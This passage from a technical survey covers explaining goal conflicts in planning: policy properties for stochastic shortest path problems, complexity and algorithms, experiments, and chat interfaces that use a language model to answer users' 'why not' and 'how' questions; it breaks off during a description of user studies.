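Almost all the methods so far assume that each action has one known outcome. A sequence of actions then fully describes a solution, and a property such as "P0 is delivered" is either true or false of it. But if wind can blow an aircraft off course, the next action has to depend on where the aircraft ends up. The solution is then a policy, which assigns an action to each state.

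*Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies* (Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2024) extends exclusions from plans to policies. Users have to express their wishes as probabilities or averages, and the conflicts become harder to compute.

### A flight in uncertain weather

The paper models tasks with uncertain action outcomes as stochastic shortest path problems (SSPs). In an SSP, unlike in a classical task, an action can lead to several states, each with a known probability. A policy is proper if it reaches a goal state with probability 1. A policy's expected cost is the average cost of following it from the initial state.

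In the paper's example, an aircraft crosses a map with four columns and three rows. It starts in column 2 of the bottom row, and the airport is in column 2 of the top row. Each action takes one time unit and moves the aircraft to the intended neighbouring cell with probability 4/5. With probability 1/5, the aircraft ends up one cell to the left of the intended one, unless the intended cell is in the leftmost column.

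The fastest policy flies straight up whenever it can. Its expected travel time follows from working backwards from the airport:

1. From the cell to the left of the airport, the aircraft has to fly right. Each attempt succeeds with probability 4/5 and otherwise leaves it where it was, so this takes 1 ÷ 4/5 = 1.25 time units on average.
2. From the cell below the airport, flying up takes one unit, and with probability 1/5 the aircraft drifts into the cell from step 1. The average is 1 + 1/5 × 1.25 = 1.25.
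3. From the cell to the left of that one, flying up takes one unit without any drift, and then step 1 applies. The average is 2.25.
4. From the start, the average is 1 + 4/5 × 1.25 + 1/5 × 2.25 = 2.45.

Suppose the user also wants to avoid thunderstorms and areas with heavy traffic. Two extra state variables record whether the aircraft has entered a thunderstorm or a heavy-traffic area. Without wind, the direct route avoids traffic but crosses a storm, and no plan avoids both, so the two wishes form a minimal conflict. With wind, no proper policy is certain to avoid the storms. The same policy avoids them on some flights but not others, so "avoids thunderstorms" is no longer simply true or false of a solution.

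### Two kinds of policy property

Steinmetz and colleagues therefore replace plan properties with two kinds of policy property, each of which is again either true or false:

- A reachability property consists of a condition G and a threshold α. A policy satisfies it if the probability that G is true when the policy ends is at least α.
- A cost property consists of a cost function c and a limit β. A policy satisfies it if its expected cost under c is at most β.

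Exclusions then work as before, with proper policies in place of plans.

In the flight example, the best possible chance of avoiding thunderstorms is about 0.78. The paper compares the policy that achieves it, drawn in red, with another drawn in green:

| Policy | Chance of avoiding thunderstorms | Chance of avoiding traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Red | about 0.78 | 0.168 |
| Green | 0.752 | 0.36 |

By accepting a slightly higher risk of storms, the user can more than double the chance of avoiding traffic, to 0.36. To raise it further, the user would have to give up any chance of avoiding storms. A user who wants at least a 0.7 chance of avoiding storms can therefore also ask for a 0.3 chance of avoiding traffic, but not a 0.5 chance.

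The two probabilities don't determine how often a flight avoids both storms and traffic. Under the green policy, between 11% (0.752 + 0.36 − 1) and 36% of flights could avoid both. A user who cares about this can make "avoids both" a single condition with its own threshold.

A cost limit applies only to the average cost, so individual flights can still exceed it. A user who needs a firmer guarantee could track fuel use as part of the state and require it to stay within the limit with, say, 95% probability.

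### Why minimality has to consider weaker thresholds

Users may not know which threshold to ask for, so listing the same property with several thresholds is useful. The list might contain expected travel times of at most 3, 5 and 8 units, and chances of avoiding storms of at least 0.70 and 0.76. In the paper's example, no policy with an expected time of at most 3 has any chance of avoiding the storms. With a limit of 5, the best possible chance is 0.752.

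Three pairs are therefore infeasible: time 3 with chance 0.70, time 3 with chance 0.76, and time 5 with chance 0.76. Each property is feasible alone, so under the old definition all three pairs are minimal conflicts. But a user who knows that 5 units are not enough for a 0.76 chance already knows that 3 units are not enough.

Steinmetz and colleagues therefore change the definition of a minimal conflict. One property relaxes another if it puts an equal or higher limit on the same cost, or if it requires the same condition, or part of it, with an equal or lower probability. A set of properties is now a minimal conflict if no policy satisfies it, but each set that results from dropping properties or replacing them with weaker ones from the list has a policy that satisfies it.

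Assuming 8 units of time are enough for a 0.76 chance, two minimal conflicts remain. They show that a 0.70 chance takes more than 3 units and a 0.76 chance takes more than 5. The user does not learn whether 6 units would be enough for a 0.76 chance, because 6 is not on the list.

In classical planning, adding a property to the list never affects the existing minimal conflicts, but it can when outcomes are uncertain. If 3 units were the only time limit on the list and 0.76 the only storm threshold, the two would form a minimal conflict. Adding the 5-unit limit replaces that conflict with a more informative one.

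### Why randomised policies have different conflicts

The exclusions apply only to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. A conflict can disappear if the policy may choose between actions at random.

An example from Schmalz and Trevizan, in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2024), shows how. There are three ways to travel from A to B:

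| Speed | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

Suppose a user wants to spend at most 5 units each of money, fuel and time. Travelling slowly takes too long, travelling at medium speed costs too much, and travelling fast burns too much fuel. Any two limits can be met together, but no single speed meets all three, so the three limits form a minimal conflict. But a traveller who goes slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4 spends an average of 2.6 units of money, 4.2 of fuel and 5 of time, and these averages are within all three limits.

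This does not make deterministic conflicts too strict, because every trip under the randomised policy takes 7 units of time or burns 9 units of fuel, and so breaks one of the limits. Schmalz and Trevizan add that randomised policies may violate aviation rules, can raise ethical issues in medicine, and make coordination and accountability harder.

The flight example depends on the same restriction. The fastest policy flies straight to the airport with probability 4/5 × 4/5 = 0.64, so it avoids traffic at least that often. If the pilot tossed a fair coin before take-off to choose between this policy and the green one, the chance of avoiding storms would be at least 0.376 and the chance of avoiding traffic at least 0.5. No deterministic policy achieves both of these minimums.

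A policy may also need to remember what has happened. In an example from *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026), the best policy repeats one action until it has visited a certain state, then switches to a different action. A policy that considers only the current state and the time cannot do this. Variables like those that record storms and traffic supply this memory by making the relevant history part of the state.

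### How hard it is to test a set of properties

Every exclusion depends on whether some policy satisfies a given set of properties. Steinmetz and colleagues prove how hard this question is for tasks described compactly by state variables, where n yes-or-no variables can stand for 2ⁿ states:

| Setting | Does a solution exist? | Can the properties hold together? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
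| Uncertain outcomes, randomised policies | EXP-complete | EXP-complete |
| Uncertain outcomes, deterministic policies | EXP-complete | EXP-complete for one property, NEXP-complete for two or more |

EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions it can check in exponential time, although finding a solution may take longer. An NEXP-complete problem is therefore harder than an EXP-complete one unless the two classes are the same. Testing two or more properties for deterministic policies is harder than planning in this sense, which is not the case in classical planning.

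A single property is easier to test because the planner can optimise for it directly. To test whether a 0.76 chance of avoiding storms is possible, it computes the best possible chance, about 0.78, and compares the two. With two properties, knowing the best value for each is not enough, because the two values may come from different policies. The hardness proof builds on an earlier proof by Feinberg, which uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem of deciding whether a route can visit every node of a graph exactly once and return to its start.

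If the states are listed one by one instead, the question can be answered in polynomial time for randomised policies but is NP-complete for deterministic ones. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) reports an algorithm that finds nearly optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time. The problem remains hard for compact descriptions because the list of states can be exponentially long.

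### Testing combinations one at a time

In classical planning, a single search through the reachable states can find every conflict, because each final state shows which properties a plan can satisfy together. This no longer works when outcomes are uncertain, because reaching a state where the aircraft has avoided both storms and traffic shows only that some flight can avoid both, not how likely a policy is to do so.

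Steinmetz and colleagues therefore return to testing each combination separately, as in systematic weakening and strengthening. Each result now applies to more than subsets and supersets. If a set is feasible, so are all its relaxed versions, and if it is infeasible, so are all its stricter versions. In the flight example, if 5 units are not enough for a 0.76 chance, neither are 3, so the algorithm does not need to test 3. It also skips sets that contain two versions of the same property.

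The constraint-solving method MARCO chooses the next set by using a program that solves logical formulas to find one that is still unsettled. It picks sets in an order that ensures every infeasible set it records is already minimal. The user can therefore stop the computation at any time and still have correct, though possibly incomplete, results.

#### The test as a flow problem

Each test is a mixed-integer program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its main variables are x(s,a), the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s. For the fastest flight, these numbers are 1 at the start, 0.8 in the cell below the airport, 0.2 in the cell to the left of that one, and 0.45 in the cell to the left of the airport. They add up to the expected time of 2.45.

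The numbers behave like water flowing through pipes. One unit enters at the initial state and divides according to the probabilities of the outcomes. Whatever flows into a state but not out of it is the probability that the policy stops there. The program requires all the flow to stop in goal states, and adds one constraint for each property:

- For a cost property, the sum of x(s,a) · c(a) over all states and actions must be at most β.
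- For a reachability property, the flow that stops in states where G is true must be at least α.

For randomised policies this is enough, and the result is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. For deterministic policies, the program also needs a variable D(s,a) for each state and action, equal to 1 if the policy takes that action there and 0 otherwise:

x(s,a) ≤ K · D(s,a)

Here K is a large constant. At most one D(s,a) per state may equal 1, and stopping counts as one of the choices. If stopping did not count, the program would allow half the flow to stop in a state and the other half to continue, which is impossible under a deterministic policy.

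Building this program for every reachable state is often too slow. The faster versions adapt two existing algorithms, i-dual and i²-dual, which start with a small part of the state space and expand it only where the current best policy leads. Both use optimistic estimates of costs and probabilities for the unexplored part. If even the optimistic program has no solution, the properties conflict, and the algorithm can stop without exploring the rest. I²-dual puts the estimates inside the program, so they take all the properties into account at once.

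#### How a badly chosen constant creates false conflicts

The constant K must be at least as large as every x(s,a). Schmalz and Trevizan point out that if K is too small, the program may find no solution even though a suitable policy exists. An explanation would then include a conflict that does not exist. If K is far too large, numerical errors can make the program accept a slightly randomised policy, which could hide a real conflict.

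They note that Steinmetz and colleagues choose K by hand, and they prove a bound that is always large enough. The bound is 1/p raised to the number of non-goal states, where p is the smallest probability of any outcome. But it is far too large in practice. For the 11 map cells other than the airport, it is 5¹¹, or nearly 49 million, although the fastest policy takes each action at most once on average.

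One of their remedies is to raise K step by step until the program finds a policy. This never ends if no policy exists, so it is unsuitable for finding conflicts. The other remedy is to give the solver the constraint directly, that at most one x(s,a) per state may be above zero, which requires no constant. It also performed better in most of their experiments and seems the natural choice for explanations.

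### Computing the best policies first

The second method ignores the thresholds at first. It treats every cost and probability as an objective and computes the non-dominated policies. A policy is non-dominated if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The red and green policies are both non-dominated because red is better at avoiding storms and green is better at avoiding traffic.

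Testing a set of properties then only requires looking for a policy on the list that meets all the thresholds. If there is none, the properties conflict. Green shows that a 0.7 chance of avoiding storms is compatible with a 0.3 chance of avoiding traffic. The list does not depend on the thresholds, so users can change them without starting a new search.

The program finds the policies one by one. Each must beat every earlier policy on at least one objective, and a weighted sum of the objectives ensures that no other policy dominates it. The program stops when no such policy remains. With deterministic policies, the list of distinct results is finite, but it can be very long.

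To keep the list manageable, "beat" means an improvement of at least ε, which Steinmetz and colleagues set to 0.05 in their experiments. With this threshold, the answers are no longer guaranteed to be correct. In the flight example, red improves on green's chance of avoiding storms by only about 0.03, and it is worse on traffic and time. If the program found green first, it would never add red, and a user asking for a 0.76 chance would wrongly be told that it is impossible.

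This method should be faster when there are few non-dominated policies but many combinations of properties to test. Testing each combination separately should be faster when many policies are nearly equivalent, or when the user needs only one explanation.

### What the experiments found

Steinmetz and colleagues compared the methods on 1,047 tasks, with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. The tasks fall into three groups:

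- Nine domains come from planning competitions and earlier research. Each original goal became a reachability property, with a threshold of 60%, 75% or 90% of the best possible chance of achieving all the goals together. A cost limit of 25%, 50% or 75% of the cheapest path to the goal applied throughout.
- In Search and Rescue, an agent looks for two to four possible victims on a grid. The properties require it to rescue each victim with certainty and to stay within various limits on expected time and fuel.
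- Beluga comes from a company that stores incoming parts in racks until its production lines request them, in an order that is not known in advance. The properties concern the chance of serving every line, the number of unused racks and the number of times parts move between racks.

The table shows how many tasks each method solved, using i²-dual for both methods and for randomised policies. For comparison, it includes a planner that only maximises the probability of reaching the original goal. The times are averages over the tasks that both methods solved.

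| Domain | Tasks | Single best policy | Randomised policies | Separate tests | Policies first | Seconds, separate tests | Seconds, policies first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 135 | 108 | 66 | 50 | 49 | 14.7 | 86.8 |
| Elevators | 135 | 135 | 82 | 69 | 47 | 2.9 | 46.5 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 126 | 126 | 63 | 50 | 41 | 17.6 | 11.4 |
| NoMystery | 45 | 36 | 19 | 18 | 13 | 2.1 | 12.5 |
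| Random | 108 | 72 | 68 | 56 | 60 | 33.5 | 20.7 |
| Rovers | 90 | 90 | 74 | 63 | 44 | 30.0 | 46.0 |
| Schedule | 90 | 45 | 53 | 51 | 54 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| TPP | 90 | 90 | 35 | 26 | 12 | 13.0 | 58.0 |
| Zenotravel | 63 | 54 | 28 | 28 | 25 | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| Search and Rescue | 75 | 75 | 67 | 36 | 0 | – | – |
| Beluga | 90 | 90 | 54 | 50 | 10 | 42.1 | 773.4 |
| Total | 1,047 | 921 | 609 | 497 | 355 | | |

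The paper describes the two methods as similar overall, but separate tests solved 142 more tasks than computing the policies first. Computing the policies first solved more tasks only in Random and Schedule. It solved none in Search and Rescue and few in Beluga, because these domains have too many non-dominated policies that are almost indistinguishable.

Gradual exploration of the state space greatly increased the number of tasks solved. With separate tests, the method that builds the full program solved only 170 tasks and often ran out of time during the first test. The adapted i-dual solved 453 and i²-dual 497. On average, i²-dual examined half as many states as i-dual, though its extra computation outweighed this benefit in Elevators and Beluga.

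#### What makes these explanations expensive?

Finding the conflicts was harder than finding a single best policy, with 497 tasks solved compared with 921. Steinmetz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the additional constraints rather than the restriction to deterministic policies, because allowing randomised policies raised the total only to 609. That explanation fits most domains, but in Search and Rescue the number rose from 36 to 67, so the restriction seems to matter a great deal there.

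The faster computation for randomised policies could also be used to approximate the conflicts for deterministic ones. Deterministic policies are a special case of randomised policies, so any set of properties that conflicts for randomised policies also conflicts for deterministic ones. The approximation would therefore never include a false conflict, but it would miss some real ones, such as the one among money, fuel and time. The approximations that Eifler and colleagues use in classical planning have the opposite problem, since they can include false conflicts.

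#### When computing the policies first might pay off

Once the list of policies is complete, each explanation takes a fraction of a second. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that this could help users who ask several questions in a row, but they did not test it.

The benefit of finding the policies probably depends on how often users change the thresholds. If separate tests have already found all the minimal conflicts, the program can look up the answer to any question about the listed thresholds, so only new thresholds require more computation. In Beluga, finding the policies took about 18 times as long as one round of separate tests, so it would save time only after about 18 rounds, and only in the few tasks where it finishes.

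### Faster searches for policies since 2024

Later research has mostly improved the search for policies under constraints, which is the slow part of each test. Proving quickly that no policy exists is especially important for explanations, because every conflict requires such a proof. Schmalz and Trevizan compared their version of i²-dual with an algorithm by Hong and Williams on a small block-stacking task with limits that no policy could meet. Their version proved within a second that no policy existed, while Hong and Williams's algorithm had gone through 3,000 policies after 30 minutes without reaching an answer.

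*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) presents CARL, a faster algorithm for finding randomised policies. CARL combines the costs into one weighted sum, finds the best policies for that sum, and adjusts the weights until it can mix these policies into one that meets every limit. It solved 1,264 of 1,290 problems, compared with 808 for the best earlier methods.

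CARL would not necessarily speed up explanations by as much. In a domain where a printer's components can fail, i²-dual was still faster than CARL when the limit on failures was tight, and conflicts arise precisely where limits are tight. CARL also handles only limits on expected costs, so it would need an extension for reachability properties.

*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) suggests a way to learn more from each failed test. Its algorithm fixes some of a policy's choices and checks whether any way of making the remaining choices can reach the target. If none can, it removes the fixed choices that didn't contribute to the failure. In one example, two of the three fixed choices are enough to rule out success, so the algorithm can skip every policy that contains those two. These conflicts are between a policy's actions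 rather than a user's wishes, but the same idea could make each test faster.

The project that funded Steinmetz and colleagues also built a prototype that explains conflicts between fuel, time, cost and safety in decisions about diverting Airbus flights, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects.

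## How are conflicts turned into answers to a user's questions?

A parent who asks "Can I still cook dinner?" needs only the minimal conflicts that involve dinner and the current plan, explained in ordinary words. Researchers have built several tools that select and explain these conflicts, first with fixed questions and later through a chat.

### One round of planning and questioning

The 2020 tool by Eifler and Hoffmann runs in a web browser and has four columns. They show a picture of the task, the current plan with the properties it satisfies, the questions and answers, and a list of properties to choose from for the next plan. In their example task, two trucks have three units of fuel each, and every stretch of road uses one unit. Package 0 has priority, so every plan must deliver it. One round works like this:

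1. The user ticks the properties that the next plan must satisfy. In the example they tick nothing beyond the delivery of package 0.
2. The planner looks for any plan that satisfies the ticked properties. The tool then lists these properties, the ones that the plan satisfies by chance (two in the example) and the ones it does not satisfy.
3. The user selects an unsatisfied property, and the tool treats this as the question of why the plan does not satisfy it.
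4. After reading the answer, the user ticks a new set of properties and the next round begins.

In the example, the user asks why the blue truck does not visit the cafe. The answer is that package 3 would then not arrive, or packages 2 and 3 would travel in different trucks. Judging by the paper's own list of conflicts, this is misleading, because the conflict behind the answer also includes the delivery of package 4 to the packing station. If the current plan doesn't include that delivery, the blue truck can visit the cafe without the user losing either of the other two properties. If it does, the user could give up that delivery instead, which the answer doesn't mention.

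The likely cause is the rule for shortening answers. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, a 2021 workshop paper by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues that used the same tool, takes each conflict that contains the property in question and deletes any members that the current plan does not satisfy. A conflict among four properties can then look like a conflict among three. Their 2022 paper, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, instead keeps a conflict only if the plan satisfies all its other members. This rule is correct because a conflict does not stop the user from adding a property when the plan leaves another property in that conflict unsatisfied.

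The 2022 platform distinguishes three situations. If the property a user asks about conflicts with the properties they have enforced, the answer lists what they would have to give up. If it is compatible with them, the answer is "Actually yes", and the user can add it. If no plan satisfies the enforced properties, the user can ask why, and the answer lists the conflicts among them. Eifler and Hoffmann's tool also offers this last option, but they built it after their 2020 user study. Almost all six test users in that study began by selecting properties that no plan could satisfy together, and most of them complained that they could not ask what was wrong.

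### Six kinds of question

Fouilhé and colleagues extended the range to six kinds of question, which they collected by interviewing future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. Their running example has three goals: shopping, cooking dinner and the children's match. The only minimal conflict is {cooking, match}, because both take place in the evening. The paper misprints this conflict as two separate sets, {cooking} and {match}, which would mean that neither activity was possible. Those two sets are the minimal corrections, since giving up either activity resolves the conflict.

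| Situation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The user enforces all three goals and no plan exists | Why is the task unsolvable? | Cooking and the match conflict. |
| | How can I make it solvable? | Give up cooking or the match. |
| The plan includes shopping and the match | Why does it not include cooking? | Cooking conflicts with the match. |
| | What if I enforce cooking? | You could no longer go to the match. |
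| | Can I cook? | No. |
| | How can I cook? | Give up the match. |

The paper counts every type except "why not" as new, although the earlier tools could already explain why there was no plan.

Fouilhé and colleagues assume that someone who asks "Can I cook?" wants to keep everything the plan already achieves, so the answer is "no" even though the parents could cook if they skipped the match. They base this assumption on sample answers from human planners, who never considered giving up a goal that the plan satisfied. A user who means the question more broadly would be misled by a bare "no" and would have to ask "how" to learn that skipping the match makes cooking possible.

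Unlike the 2022 platform, the new tool also considers properties that the plan satisfies but the user hasn't enforced. Suppose the parents enforce only shopping, and the planner happens to include the match. If they ask why the plan leaves out cooking, the 2022 platform would reply that they can cook as well, because shopping and cooking are compatible. The new tool would report the conflict with the match. Both replies are correct. Mentioning only enforced properties, as one test user in 2020 wanted, keeps answers short, but the new tool's rule warns users before they lose a property they hadn't enforced.

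### How the tool computes "why not" and "how"

Let T be the goals that the current plan satisfies, F the goals it does not satisfy, and Q the goals in the question, all of which belong to F. The answer to "why not" comes from the minimal conflicts:

why-not(Q) = min { K \ Q : K is a minimal conflict and K ⊆ T ∪ Q }

The program takes every minimal conflict whose members are each in the plan or in the question, and removes the question's goals from each conflict. The operator "min" then discards any resulting set that contains another. "What if" and "can" questions use the same result with different wording.

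The answer to "how" comes from the minimal corrections:

how(Q) = min { R \ F : R is a minimal correction and R ∩ Q = ∅ }

Here the program takes every correction that leaves the requested goals alone, and removes the goals that the plan does not satisfy anyway.

In the family example, T is {shopping, match}, and both F and Q are {cooking}. For "why not", the conflict {cooking, match} qualifies, and removing cooking leaves {match}. For "how", the formula excludes the correction {cooking} because it would give up the goal the user wants, leaving the correction {match}. Both formulas therefore return {match}, and the answers differ only in wording.

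With more than one conflict, the results differ. The truck task with four properties has the minimal conflicts {2,3} and {1,2,4} and the minimal corrections {2}, {1,3} and {3,4}. Suppose the plan satisfies properties 1, 3 and 4, and the user asks about property 2. "Why not" returns {3} and {1,4}, while "how" returns {1,3} and {3,4}. To get property 2, the user must give up at least one property from every "why not" set, and can do so by giving up all the properties in either "how" set. The "how" sets are the minimal hitting sets of the "why not" sets.

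The special cases are also reversed. An empty list means that nothing prevents the request if the user asked "why not", but that the request is impossible if the user asked "how". If the list contains the empty set, the answer to "why not" is that the requested goals cannot hold together, and the answer to "how" is that the user need not give up anything. For example, if the plan satisfies only properties 3 and 4 and the user asks how to add property 1, the correction {2} qualifies. Since the plan already doesn't satisfy property 2, this correction reduces to the empty set, and the user can add property 1 without giving up either of the other two.

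### Adding a language model

Fouilhé and colleagues also built a chat interface, which lets users ask questions in their own words. A language model performs four separate roles in it:

- The question suggester looks at the current plan and the conversation so far, and offers one to three questions as buttons. Fouilhé and colleagues added it after a pilot study in which lay users often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range of them.
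- The question translator turns the user's words into a question type and a set of goals. "How can I find time to cook dinner?" becomes the type "how" with the goal "cook dinner".
- The goal translator writes a temporal-logic formula if the question mentions a goal that is not yet on the list.
- The explanation translator receives the computed sets and words the answer, for example that the parents would need to cancel the match.

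An ordinary planner computes the plans, and a separate program finds the conflicts and corrections with the 2020 algorithms. All four roles use the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini, with different instructions and five to twelve worked examples each. Each round of planning has its own conversation history so that the model does not mix up conflicts from different plans. Before the answer appears, the interface also shows the user the system's interpretation of the question, so that they can notice a mistake.

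One question can require several queries. For example, "Can I enforce more goals?" leads to a separate query for every goal that the user has not enforced, which saves the user from clicking through the goals one by one. In the user study, participants with the chat asked 11.4 questions on average, which produced 41.7 queries.

The chat also makes it easier to bring up an unlisted goal, which has no stored conflicts yet. Fouilhé and colleagues computed all the conflicts before the study because finding them takes so long, and they could do this only because the list of goals was fixed. Outside a study, the program would need to find only the conflicts that contain the new goal, but the user would still have to wait.

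#### How often does it understand the question?

Participants chose 62% of their 1,679 questions from the suggestions. Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 random questions by hand and found that the translator had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91 of them. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. If suggestions were as common in the sample as they were overall, the same model wrote most of the sampled questions, so accuracy may be lower for questions that users type themselves.

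Most errors were about where to send the question. Sometimes the translator asked for unnecessary clarification. At other times it treated a new question as a follow-up and passed it to the explanation translator without running the program that finds conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues report that after such errors the user typically had to send one more message. Mistaking a new question for a follow-up seems riskier to me than that, because the reply can then draw only on conflicts that the model received for an earlier question.

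### Could a language model find the conflicts itself?

Fouilhé and colleagues leave the planning to specialised algorithms because they think language models cannot reliably perform complex planning on their own. That premise is out of date for the strongest models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), one of the papers they cite for it, now reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found valid plans for 245 of 360 newly generated competition tasks, while the best classical planner solved 234. The premise does hold for the kind of model in the chat interface, GPT-4.1-mini, since even the larger GPT-4.1 solved only 20.

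Results from October 2026 are stronger still. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked models for complete solutions to 320 puzzles, three times each, without tools or feedback. Each puzzle needed at least 10 to 40 moves. Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every puzzle on every attempt, but only 27% of Astra's solutions, 24% of Fable 5's and 10% of Opus 5.5's were as short as possible. Even Astra used about eight more moves than necessary on average.

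Those extra moves matter because oversubscribed tasks have a limited budget. If a combination of goals is feasible only with a nearly optimal plan, a longer plan found by a model would exceed the budget, and a tool that relied on the model would report a conflict that does not exist.

The opposite error is also possible. A conflict means that no plan exists, and a model that is good at finding plans may fail to detect this. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten unsolvable tasks among its 50. The systems tested detected that a task was unsolvable in fewer than 10% of episodes, although they almost never declared a solvable task impossible. A tool built on such a system would miss most conflicts. But the four models tested included the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and the newest models may do much better.

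The case for a separate solver now rests mainly on guarantees and computing requirements. A validator can check any plan that a language model proposes, but Corrêa and colleagues note that the model may miss plans that exist, so its failure to find one doesn't prove that there is none. The exact algorithms search every state that could matter, so the conflicts they find are correct for the task as modelled. They also run on a single processor, whereas the language models need large clusters. This difference grows with the number of goal combinations to test, which reaches 524,288 for 19 goals.

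### Choosing among hundreds of conflicts

The main task in the study by Fouilhé and colleagues had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. The formulas discard those irrelevant to the question and the current plan, but many may remain, and the template interface lists them all. This was already a problem in 2020, when all six test users wanted the answer display improved, especially for answers with several conflicts.

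Fouilhé and colleagues argue that a single set is enough to answer any of the six types of question. This is true of "how" questions, because each correction is a complete remedy, but only partly true of "why not" questions. In the truck task, "because of property 3" correctly explains why the plan does not satisfy property 2. A user who gives up property 3, though, will find that property 2 is still impossible, because it also conflicts with properties 1 and 4 together. If an interface has room for only one set, a correction is usually more useful than a conflict.

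#### By size or by preference

The simplest criterion for choosing a set is its size. Small sets are easy to read, but the smallest correction may include a property the user is unwilling to give up.

Junker's method, *QUICKXPLAIN*, follows the user's ranking instead. Suppose a user of the truck task ranks the properties 1, 4, 2, 3, from most to least important. Adding them in this order works for 1 and 4 but fails at 2, so the conflict to show is {1,2,4}, the user's three most important properties. The other conflict, {2,3}, is smaller but includes the least important one. Skipping 2 and continuing with 3 gives the preferred solution, {1,3,4}. Junker made the method much faster by dividing the constraints into groups instead of testing them one at a time.

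The drawback is that someone has to supply the ranking. This is easier than giving every goal a number, but users who are still working out what they want may not have a stable ranking either. Fouilhé and colleagues mention that a tool could collect preferences during the conversation, but theirs does not. They instruct its language model that weighing the goals is the user's job.

#### By summary

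A summary can cover several conflicts at once. One of the worked examples for the explanation translator has seven enforced activities and five conflicts:

- Cooking lunch conflicts separately with Alice's basketball, with Alice hanging out with friends and with the laundry.
- Alice's homework conflicts with hanging out.
- Basketball, hanging out and the laundry cannot all happen together.

The most useful summary is probably that giving up both lunch and hanging out resolves all five conflicts. The other three minimal corrections each require giving up three activities. Yet the example's model answer lists all five conflicts and offers to say more. The user learns of the two-activity solution only after asking which conflicts would remain without lunch. Since the translator learns how to summarise from such examples, the designer of each application largely decides how much users are told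 at first.

Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the summaries were correct, which they considered out of scope. The instructions limit the model to the conflicts and corrections it receives, but it could still misread them, because the two lists look alike and need opposite readings. A model that confused them could tell the user to give up only one goal from a correction when the user must give up all of them.

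Related work suggests that computing the reasons first helps. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that explains project schedules and degree plans. For example, a student might ask why the system recommends a course on cybersecurity instead of one on computational finance. The program adds the student's alternative as a constraint and requires a better solution than that alternative allows. A solver then extracts a smallest set of constraints that rules out such a solution. Templates turn these constraints into short reasons, the program connects the reasons in a graph, and a language model writes the answer from the graph. Explanations written from the graph included more of the relevant reasons and had fewer errors than those written without it. Without the graph, a model might call a feasible alternative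 impossible, or mention "constraints" without specifying which.

A program could also check the finished text. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) describes translating an explanation back into a set of facts and comparing that set with the original.

According to *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, this gives an exact test whenever a program can extract the facts and compare them. The paper suggests several applications, including proofs that a planning task is unsolvable. A good summary would fail such a test because it leaves facts out on purpose, but a program can still check each claim the summary makes. To confirm that giving up both lunch and hanging out is enough, it only has to verify that each of the five conflicts contains at least one of the two.

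## Do conflict explanations help people choose better plans?

Since 2020, researchers have run several experiments on how conflict explanations affect the plans people choose. In the most informative one, crowd workers found better plans with explanations than without in two of three planning tasks. In a later experiment, there was almost no difference between the plans people chose using a chat and those they chose using a menu of fixed questions.

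All the experiments measure the quality of a plan in points. The experimenters assign points to each plan property, and participants look for a feasible combination worth as many points as possible. Participants can see the points, but the planner and the explanations don't use them. In the family example from Fouilhé and colleagues, the match is worth three points, cooking two and shopping one. Cooking and the match conflict, so the best choice is the match and shopping, for four points.

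### A first test with six researchers

Eifler and Hoffmann tested their 2020 tool with six planning researchers from their own university. All six knew the explanation method but had never used the tool or seen the example task, which had two trucks and 11 properties. Only three of them could ask why a plan did not satisfy a property. Each participant had up to ten rounds of planning to collect as many of the 14 points as possible.

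The three researchers who had explanations all reached 9 points. They needed 6.3 rounds on average and asked about four questions each. The three without explanations averaged 7.3 points, but one of them gave up after five rounds. The other two used all ten rounds and averaged 8.5 points, so one person's early exit accounts for most of the gap in points. Eifler and Hoffmann warn against relying on such small numbers.

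It seems more striking that the researchers with explanations stopped at 9 points when 14 were possible, although they knew the method well and had rounds left. This may be because each answer shows what the user would have to give up in the current plan to gain one more property. That helps the user improve the plan step by step, but it may not reveal a much better plan that satisfies quite different properties.

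### Crowd workers with and without explanations

The main experiment appears in two papers. Eifler and colleagues report 20 runs per group in each of three tasks in their 2021 workshop paper, and 50 in the published version from 2022. Both papers use the same tasks and quote some of the same remarks by participants, so the later results almost certainly include the earlier participants, and the two papers are best treated as reporting one experiment.

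The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and randomly assigned them to use the planning tool with or without the option to ask questions. People in both groups could select any combination of properties and see whether a plan existed, so the experiment measures how much explanations add to trial and error. Everyone received £5, plus a bonus of £1.50 for reaching 60% of the maximum points, £2 for 80% or £2.50 for 100%.

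The three tasks had different sources of conflict:

- In Transport, two trucks with limited fuel deliver five packages.
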